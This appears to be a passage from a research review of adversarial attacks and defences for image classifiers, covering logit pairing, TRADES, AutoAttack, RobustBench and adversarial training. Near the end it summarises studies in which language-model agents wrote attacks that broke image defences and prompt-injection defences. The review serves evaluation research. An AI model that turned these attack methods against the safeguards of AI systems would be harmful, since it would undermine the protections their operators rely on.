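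CLP and LSQ gave almost no robustness on either dataset. For LSQ on MNIST, using more and larger attack steps lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and restarts removed most of what remained. The reproduced model may have been weaker than the original, since Kannan and colleagues had reported 86.4% for LSQ. But they measured that figure with the same kind of short attack that had made the reproduced model look robust.

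### What a restart adds

The loss surfaces of the CLP network contained many local maxima. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times on one image and compared the final loss of each run with −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. A loss above this level guarantees an error on a ten-class problem, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine must have a probability above 0.1. For some images, only runs with a good starting point exceeded this level.

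Suppose one attack run in a thousand succeeds on an image. A single run will almost always fail, and the image will be counted as robust. With 10,000 runs, the chance that all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Mądry and colleagues saw very different behaviour on their own networks, where the final losses from 100,000 starting points clustered tightly.

With restarts, the strongest MNIST attack can need two million gradients for one image, 50,000 times as many as the default. SPSA, which estimates slopes without gradients, could not replace restarts because bumps can distort its estimates too. A single SPSA run left the LSQ network with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, so a tester who relied on SPSA to detect masking would still have greatly overestimated LSQ's robustness.

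On their code page, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, Mosbach and colleagues asked for attacks that could break such networks with less computation. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) soon developed one, *Square Attack*. It changes square patches of the image at random positions and searches by trial and error, using only the network's output scores. Because it uses no gradients, gradient masking does not affect it. It later became part of standard attack suites.

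### Whether ALP adds anything

ALP alone did much better than CLP and LSQ on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In these networks the pairing term was the only part of the loss that used attacked images, yet on MNIST the network kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, slightly above the 88.0% and 88.2% of the networks with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues report this improvement as 1.7 percentage points in their text, but the figures in their table give 0.7 to 0.9, or seven to nine images out of 1,000, which is too few to show that ALP is better. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was 3.4 to 4.0 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. ALP alone still has to run PGD during training, so it lacks the computational savings that made CLP and LSQ attractive.

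The MNIST results also show that a distorted loss surface does not always mean a weak network. In Mosbach and colleagues' plots, the loss of the ALP network had a local maximum at the original image, which should make it hard for PGD to get started, but 10,000 restarts did not break the network. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether ALP's gains were real or a better attack would remove them.

Under the default attack, adding adversarial logit pairing (ALP) to adversarial training appeared to improve accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. Under the strongest attack, ALP helped only when models trained on a mix of clean and attacked images, by 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10. When models trained only on attacked images, ALP lowered accuracy under the same attack by 2.3 points on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

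In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), penalising large logits during adversarial training, without pairing any images, recovered slightly more than half of ALP's improvement. Adding the same penalty to a network already trained with ALP only made it worse. These results suggest that ALP already restrains the logits and that some of its apparent benefit comes from doing so. However, the tests used ten-step PGD, the kind of attack that had measured LSQ's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 27.0% when the true figure was at most 1.7%. The penalty may therefore not account for the same share of any real improvement.

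### Tiny ImageNet

Mosbach and colleagues also tested a second network that Kannan and colleagues had released, which was trained on full ImageNet and then on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version with 200 classes. The table gives accuracies under attacks that target a random class, at an L∞ budget of 16/255. The attack settings are the same as on CIFAR-10. All the attacks used in training targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

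| Training | Clean | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked only, with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |
| Attacked only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Mixed, with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Mixed | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| ALP alone, released network | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| ALP alone | 53.5% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| LSQ | 49.4% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| CLP | 48.5% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |

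The released network had the highest accuracy under the default attack, but under the strongest attack its accuracy was well below that of every adversarially trained network. Its higher clean accuracy is probably due in large part to its earlier training on full ImageNet, which none of the other networks had.

ALP alone, which had matched adversarial training on MNIST, was no better here than CLP or LSQ. Adding ALP to mixed training raised accuracy under attack by 4.1 points. Adding it to training that used only attacked images raised that accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. These gains are far smaller than the improvement from 3.9% to 27.9% that Kannan and colleagues reported on ImageNet, although the networks and datasets differ.

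These experiments also tested Engstrom and colleagues' objection to targeted attacks in training. When training mixed clean and attacked images, switching to untargeted attacks raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 17.9%, and clean accuracy from 46.3% to 54.7%. Mosbach and colleagues regard the objection as confirmed, but the benefit depends on including clean images. When they trained on attacked images only, the switch lowered accuracy under attack from 16.3% to 12.5% and clean accuracy from 41.2% to 19.6%. Targeted attacks also did not explain the failure of ALP alone, which reached only 1.4% accuracy under attack when trained with untargeted ones.

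### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a more successful way to pair clean and attacked images, called TRADES. They began by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a class boundary within the budget ε.

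The two parts can conflict. In a simple example, images are points on a line divided into segments of length ε that alternate between classes A and B. A classifier that follows the segments exactly makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring segment. A classifier that always answers A is wrong half the time, but no attack can increase its error.

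TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and L is a loss such as cross-entropy. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises the network if any allowed change to the image can move its output far from the clean-image output. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on robustness.

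TRADES resembles ALP but uses a different attack. ALP attacks the label and then penalises the difference in logits at the resulting image, even though another image within the budget may have a much larger difference. In TRADES, the attack maximises the difference in outputs and training minimises that same difference, just as the attack and training in PGD training act on the same loss.

The search cannot start at the clean image, because the two outputs agree there and the gradient is zero. So TRADES first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and then takes ordinary PGD steps. On CIFAR-10 it takes ten steps of 0.007 within an L∞ radius of 0.031.

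Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes, the two terms of such a loss give an upper bound on the robust error, and that no bound of this kind can be tighter for every possible set of data. The proof does not certify a trained network, because it assumes the true maximum, which PGD only approximates, and the version for more than two classes is a heuristic extension.

In the TRADES experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. The table compares TRADES with PGD training on a wide residual network, also on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

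| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.3% | 47.0% | Not reported |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% | 48.9% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 56.4% |

Increasing the steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered TRADES's accuracy by only 0.2 points, whereas a similar increase had destroyed the accuracy of the released ALP network. Transfer attacks did less damage than white-box ones, as expected. Zhang and colleagues also report 81.2% accuracy for the last network under a C&W attack, but PGD found many more adversarial examples at the same budget, so that figure reflects how they ran the attack more than how robust the network is.

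TRADES also won the defence track of a 2018 competition on Tiny ImageNet, in which attackers could see only the predicted labels. Among about 2,000 submissions, TRADES required attackers to change the images the most, with a mean L2 distance 11.4% larger than the runner-up's.

Later attacks reduced but did not eliminate TRADES's lead over the accuracy originally reported for PGD training. Under AutoAttack, which became the standard test after 2020, the TRADES network with 1/λ = 6 has about 53% accuracy. This is about three points below the published result, a small drop compared with those for CLP, LSQ and the released ALP networks.

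*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES, which resembles logit pairing, sometimes produces networks that look more robust than they are, and connects this with the gradient masking seen in logit pairing. Because the problem appears only in some cases, the original network's good result does not show that another network trained with the same loss is robust.

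## Standard attack suites and hand-built attacks, 2019 to 2026

By early 2019, researchers had shown that most published defences were weaker than their proposers believed, usually because the proposers had not attacked them hard enough. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidelines in response. They describe robustness as a negative goal, meaning that a defender has to show that no attack works. Short of a proof, the only evidence for this is that serious attempts to find a working attack have failed. Defenders tend to believe in a defence they have worked hard on, so Carlini and colleagues ask them to switch roles completely once it is finished and try to break it.

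Running well-known attacks with default settings is not enough, because their designers tuned those settings on earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues also see no reason to test a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of detectors only to show that some detectors failed even against this attacker, and they regret not making this clear.

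Under the same guidelines, an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the threat model that the defence's proposers stated. By this rule, Sharma and Chen's L1-based attack did not refute Mądry and colleagues' L∞ claim.

Worst-case testing can be useful even when an attack is unlikely. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A deliberate search may find the fault much sooner.

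### Thirteen defences re-tested by hand

Defenders soon began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, they attacked 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, picking ones that worked in different ways. They reduced the robustness of all 13 to well below the published figures, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. All but one of the groups that built the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

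Many of the original tests reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, and stayed as close as possible to gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. Where possible, the researchers attacked the whole defence at once, including any preprocessing. When a defence had many parts, they looked for the one or two that mattered.

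One complicated defence, a generative classifier, combines three networks, four scoring terms and random sampling. Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes with many restarts, and its MNIST accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand attempts. The classifier's scores varied so much between runs that it mislabelled even unmodified test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the classifier made a mistake. Another defence passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which is mathematically equal to y. This step made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

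Tramèr and colleagues also insist on a consistent loss, meaning that a higher loss must always indicate a better attack. Cross-entropy is not always consistent. Suppose a classifier has three classes and an attacker can reach only two altered versions of an image.

| Altered image | True class | Class B | Class C | Cross-entropy | Highest other minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.08 | −0.01 |
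| Second | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

The classifier labels the first image correctly and the second incorrectly. An attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first image, so it fails however well it searches. The difference in the last column is positive only when the classifier is wrong, so an attack that maximises this difference chooses the second image.

Several of the detectors among the thirteen defences failed against an attack that copied the logits or inner features of a natural image from another class.

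### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao and colleagues (2020) designed one of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, to mask gradients. It keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, a layer with outputs (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10) passes on (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.51, the layer passes on (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0), and the later layers receive a very different input.

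On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy for a normally trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Their attacks used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. They also tried transfer attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

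Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the loss near clean images, they saw nearly flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. The gradient at an image gives only the slope of the stretch that the image is on, so it doesn't reflect the jumps.

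For example, suppose the loss falls with a slope of −1 along each stretch of width 0.01, then jumps up by 0.03. The gradient is −1 wherever it exists, so an attacker who follows it to raise the loss moves the wrong way. Over a distance of 0.03, just under 8/255, the loss three times falls by 0.01 and then jumps by 0.03, for a total rise of 0.06. The average slope over that distance is therefore +2, which the attacker can find by comparing the loss at points further apart.

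At each of 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues estimated this broader slope from 20,000 random points around the image, paired on opposite sides of it. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. PGD training without k-Winners-Take-All keeps more than 40% accuracy at this budget, so the defence had removed the benefit of adversarial training. The attack, which works much like SPSA, evaluates the network about two million times per image, far more than a routine test would.

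### AutoAttack

Building an attack by hand takes an expert's time, and results from different attacks are hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020) therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that testers don't have to tune. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four parts as two versions of an improved PGD, a boundary attack called FAB, and Square Attack.

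The improved version, Auto-PGD, sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole range allowed for a pixel, and adds momentum by carrying over a quarter of the previous move. At set checkpoints, the first after 22 of 100 steps, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far. The result therefore depends much less on the tester's choice of step size, which had hidden much of the weakness of logit squeezing.

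AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and again with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(Z(x)ᵧ − max{Z(x)ᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The ratio is positive only when the classifier is wrong, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the others have 7 and 4, the DLR is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5.

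Cross-entropy does depend on the scale of the logits. With the original logits, the true class has a probability of about 95%. After the multiplication, its probability differs from 1 by only about 10⁻¹³⁰, so the gradient disappears, as it did with defensive distillation. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR, with a slightly different denominator, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

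FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) searches for the smallest change to an image that causes an error. At each step it treats the boundary between two classes as flat and calculates the nearest point on it. Suppose the true class's logit leads the other's by 0.6 and the absolute values of the gradient of that lead add up to 20. The nearest point is then 0.6/20 = 0.03 away in L∞. FAB moves towards that point while also pulling the image back towards the original, then recalculates because the real boundary is curved. Rescaling the logits multiplies the lead and its gradient by the same factor, so the distance stays the same.

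AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients, mainly to detect gradient masking, and allows it 5,000 queries per image. If Square Attack fools the model on many images where the gradient-based attacks failed, the model's gradients were probably misleading.

The attacks run in sequence, and each one is run only on the images the classifier still gets right. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models and often found the reported accuracy was more than ten percentage points too high. *Auto-ART* (2026), a later review, reports an overestimate of more than ten points in most cases.

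### RobustBench and what it excludes

RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack its standard tool. Each leaderboard fixes the dataset, norm and budget. The budgets are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the organisers can show the lower accuracy it produces.

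The rules exclude defences whose gradients are generally zero, those that give random outputs, and those that run an optimisation loop on each image. These features closely match the shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in 2018. AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of such defences. If a defence rounds pixels, Auto-PGD and FAB have no gradient to follow, so the test relies entirely on Square Attack and its 5,000 queries.

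Auto-PGD and Square Attack both keep the image with the best loss so far, but against a randomised defence, a high loss on one run may only reflect a lucky draw. AutoAttack has a separate version that uses EOT for randomised defences. The suite does not include BPDA, because the right stand-in depends on the defence.

The exclusions make the rankings more reliable, but they leave out many published defences. Researchers can still run AutoAttack on an excluded defence and report a score that looks comparable with those on the leaderboard.

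### Curves instead of a single budget

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise AutoAttack for other reasons. A leaderboard measures accuracy at one budget, but the ranking can change as the budget grows because two models' accuracies may fall at different rates. AutoAttack also does not show how much lower a better attack could push the accuracy. Its settings are fixed, so a tester cannot use less computation for a rough answer or more for a better one.

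Scionis and colleagues instead use minimum-norm attacks, such as C&W and FAB, whose results give the accuracy at every perturbation budget. For each image, they take the smallest perturbation that any attack in a large pool finds, and they call the resulting curve of accuracy against budget the attack frontier. They score an attack, or a combination of attacks, by how close it comes to this frontier, with a maximum score of 1.

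Here is a small example with three images that the model initially classifies correctly.

| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area under curve up to 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7/3 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7/3 | 0.67 |
| Best of both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The frontier reaches zero accuracy at a distance of 3, so the areas are measured up to that point. An attack that never succeeded would have an area of 3. Attack A lowers the area by 2/3 and the frontier lowers it by 1, so A scores 0.67. B has the same score, but A and B together reach the frontier because they succeed on different images. A second attack similar to A would have added little to A's results.

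Trying every combination of attacks would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues start with none and repeatedly add the attack that improves the score most per extra query, until they reach their query limit. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network.

They tested the resulting combinations on 13 defences not used in building them. In L2, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In L1, it did so on 8 with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. In L∞, the norm that most defences target, it did so on 10, so AutoAttack remained the better test for some L∞ defences.

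The rankings also changed with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, 17 defences moved by at least five places in L2 on CIFAR-10, and all ten models moved by at least two in L∞ on ImageNet. Their own ranking compares each model's accuracy across all budgets with the best accuracy any model achieves at each one. This avoids choosing one budget, but makes a model's rank depend on which other models are in the comparison. The accuracies are also measured only against the attacks in the pool, so they cannot rule out a stronger attack of a new kind.

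### Testing the attack

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test of whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defense. The test modifies the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists for each test image, then runs the attack on the modified network. If the attack cannot find those examples, its failure on the original network is not evidence of robustness.

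For each image, they sample points close to it and at least one point near the edge of the budget. They replace the network's last layer with a two-class layer, leave the rest of the defence unchanged, and train the new layer to separate the close points from those near the edge. Each point near the edge now has a different class from the image and lies within the budget, so it is an adversarial example by construction. The task must also be hard enough that random guessing does not solve it.

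For 11 of 13 published defences, the original attack failed the test, while stronger attacks that had broken the defences passed. Running the test before publication would thus have shown most of these defenders that their attack was too weak. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an attack that succeeds with the new last layer may still fail with the original one.

### Later defences that failed

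Researchers continued to publish defences with misleading tests after AutoAttack became standard. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, which shows a network an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. In their AutoAttack tests, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to that of the best adversarially trained models. The defence also makes random changes to the image, a feature that RobustBench excludes. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues cut the defence's accuracy to 11% with an attack designed for it.

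Sabre, a defence that filters out parts of an image it treats as noise and then reconstructs the image, was accepted at a leading security conference in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed signs of gradient masking and traced them to a bug in the test code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to 0%. A revised version added a component that contained a second bug, and changing one more line brought accuracy below that of an undefended baseline. Carlini reduced the accuracy of a third version to 0% by disabling one line during the attack.

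Neither case required a new attack technique. Sabre's weakness was in its code, and a person had to read that code to find out why the gradients were wrong.

### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. That is true of a fixed suite such as AutoAttack, but a language-model agent is less limited because it can read a defence's code, write an attack for it, then run and revise the attack.

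Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures how well agents break defences against adversarial examples. From 612,495 papers, they used automatic filters and manual checks to find 211 varied defences with public code. They could run the code from only 46 of these papers, which gave them 51 real-world implementations. The rest failed mostly because the code relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. They added 24 exercise defences from a self-study course, which had rewritten published methods in simple code.

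The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions within an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. General-purpose coding agents did not break any of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps:

1. Get the defence to classify an image.
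2. Make the calculation differentiable.
3. Run FGSM to check that the gradient is useful.
4. Extend FGSM into an iterative attack.

The conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added results for newer models. The table shows the share of defences broken by agents using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, and by the best combination of agents.

| Agent | Exercise defences | Real-world defences |
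|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination | 87% | 37% |

Most of the early failures involved software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real-world defences to classify images correctly and made 22 of them differentiable. It ran a working FGSM attack on 13 and broke 11. None of the models in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old TensorFlow release, because they kept calling functions that release did not have.

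The agents also struggled with gradient masking. In one case the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which is useless for an attack. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, Carlini and colleagues never saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet find the right fix. Its successes therefore came largely from getting ordinary PGD to run on untidy code, and involved little of the diagnosis that Tramèr and colleagues had in mind.

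The scores are also not directly comparable with Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen out of thirteen, because the defences differ and halving the accuracy is a fairly easy target. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which a model might have seen in training. But giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much, so memory probably explains little of its success.

Agents have since done well on related problems. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The assistants then wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods against language models. For images, *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) used agents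 to tune and blend three known attacks, including C&W, and the resulting attacks transferred better between models. The agents adjusted the attacks to each image instead of working out how a particular defence might fail.

In mid-2025, agents broke 37% of the real-world image defences without a person designing each attack, which shows that the 2020 statement was too strong. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so current models would probably break more. The first agents cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so a defender could afford to run one before publication, though a failed attack would be weak evidence that an expert would also fail.

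## Adversarial training with more data and larger models, 2019 to 2026

Adversarial training held up in the re-tests that broke most other defences, and its robust accuracy has kept rising. The min-max method of Mądry and colleagues has changed little since 2017. Later researchers mainly changed when training stops, how many images it uses and how large the networks are. RobustBench tests published networks with AutoAttack, so its figures can be compared across years. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES).

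| Year | Main change | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Better training settings and a larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a diffusion model | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

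The 2024 network still led the list in April 2026, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no newer model on it that July. Bunzel gives the record as 75.3%, for a version of the same network with an extra operation called MeanSparse. But Auto-PGD combined with BPDA reduces that version's accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that longer PGD training can make a network less robust on new images, whereas longer ordinary training rarely makes a network worse on them. Their CIFAR-10 network reached its best robust accuracy soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. After that, the loss on attacked training images kept falling while accuracy on attacked test images got worse. They called this robust overfitting and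 found it on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Best accuracy under PGD | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training. It also explains much of the apparent progress since 2017. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% accuracy for TRADES from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training did as well as TRADES once they stopped it early. Both early-stopped results benefit from using the test images to choose the checkpoint, so a separate set of images would give a fairer estimate. The two methods also score close together under AutoAttack, at 53.4% for early-stopped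 PGD training and 53.1% for TRADES, although the PGD network was larger.

Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images. None of these alone did much better than early stopping. Extra unlabelled images sometimes did, but the results varied widely between checkpoints.

Many later networks also use weight averaging. After each update, the trainer moves a second copy of the weights slightly towards the current ones, for example by 0.5% of the difference, and uses this copy for testing. RobustBench lists a 2021 network at 62.5% robust accuracy with averaging and 61.6% without, a much smaller difference than extra images made.

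### Why robustness needs more images

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues studied a simple model in which robust classification needs far more images than ordinary classification, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Suppose an image has 100,000 values, each equal to the image's class (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a variance of 1,000. A classifier can learn a weight for each value by reversing the signs of the training images from class −1 and then averaging all the training images. The ideal weight is 1, but with n images each weight has a typical error of √(1000/n).

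With ten images, the typical error is 10, ten times the ideal weight. The errors mostly cancel on an unmodified image, and the classifier is right about 84% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.5 exploits all the errors at once, as in the 784-pixel example, and brings accuracy close to zero. Robustness becomes possible only at roughly 250 images, when the typical error falls to 2.

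The additional images do not need human labels. Carmon and colleagues first trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on the 50,000 labelled images. They used it to label 500,000 similar images from a larger collection, then trained a new network on both sets with a version of the TRADES loss. Under their strongest PGD attack, accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network. On SVHN, replacing the predicted labels with the true ones added at most one percentage point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* independently reached a similar conclusion. In its CIFAR-10 tests, unlabelled images gave more than 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

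Gowal and colleagues made the next large improvement in October 2020, and their RobustBench entries help separate its causes. With better training settings, a network of the same design as Carmon and colleagues' reached 62.8%, about three points more than theirs. A larger network reached 65.9%, a gain of another three points. Without any extra images, the larger network reached only 57.1%, so the images contributed almost nine points.

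Researchers then turned to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise from random pixels. In 2021 a network trained with 100 million generated images reached 66.1%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.7% with the same architecture and half as many images from a better generator. Generated images also nearly eliminated robust overfitting. Without them, the best checkpoint came after 86 of 400 passes through the training data, while with 20 million it came at the end.

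The same approach leads the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, but with only 42.7% robust accuracy and 75.2% clean accuracy.

### One-step training and its sudden collapse

PGD training uses most of its computation to run the attack, so researchers returned to one-step training. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter started FGSM from a random point within the budget, much as Tramèr and colleagues had done. Their small CIFAR-10 network has 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 44.0% of the much wider network that Mądry and colleagues trained.

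With one-step training, however, accuracy under PGD can drop to almost zero within a single pass through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Wong, Rice and Kolter called this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, which is gradual and mainly affects new images, it destroys robustness on the training images too.

As in the failures of 2016 and 2017, training distorts the loss surface until the single-step attack produces harmless perturbations. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) showed that even one filter can make a network non-linear enough for this to happen. They also found that starting the attack from a random point does not prevent the collapse and helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller on average.

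Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

average of 1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

Here η is a random change within the budget. The penalty is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions, so minimizing it keeps the loss closer to linear. A small network trained this way has 43.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another precaution, which takes less compute, is to run PGD on a few training images from time to time and stop training when accuracy collapses.

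Larger budgets make the collapse more likely. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained CIFAR-100 networks at four L∞ budgets. N-FGSM, a one-step method that uses stronger noise, came within about a point of ten-step PGD training at the three smaller budgets but fell to 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the largest. Adding a penalty on images whose loss behaves abnormally during the attack prevented the collapse, but accuracy reached only 3.5%, compared with 4.1% for PGD training, so neither method gave useful robustness at that budget.

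One-step adversarial training can also fail in other norms. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) trained three kinds of CIFAR-10 network against attacks that change up to 20 pixels. One-step training left all three with less than 1% accuracy under attack. Smoothing the loss raised this to between 58.9% and 78.6%.

### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

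Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more computation alone could solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using seven settings that produced images of different quality. They then fitted the loss under attack to

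L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E does not. Lower-quality images raise both B and E. The loss is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images.

Training a network of size N on a dataset of size D takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. To minimize predicted loss as computation increases, N should grow in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.48, and D in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.52. With a hundred times the computation, the network should be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger.

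By this rule, the 2023 record network was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more images, with the same total computation, and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. They then used a larger network and more computation to reach the record of 73.7%.

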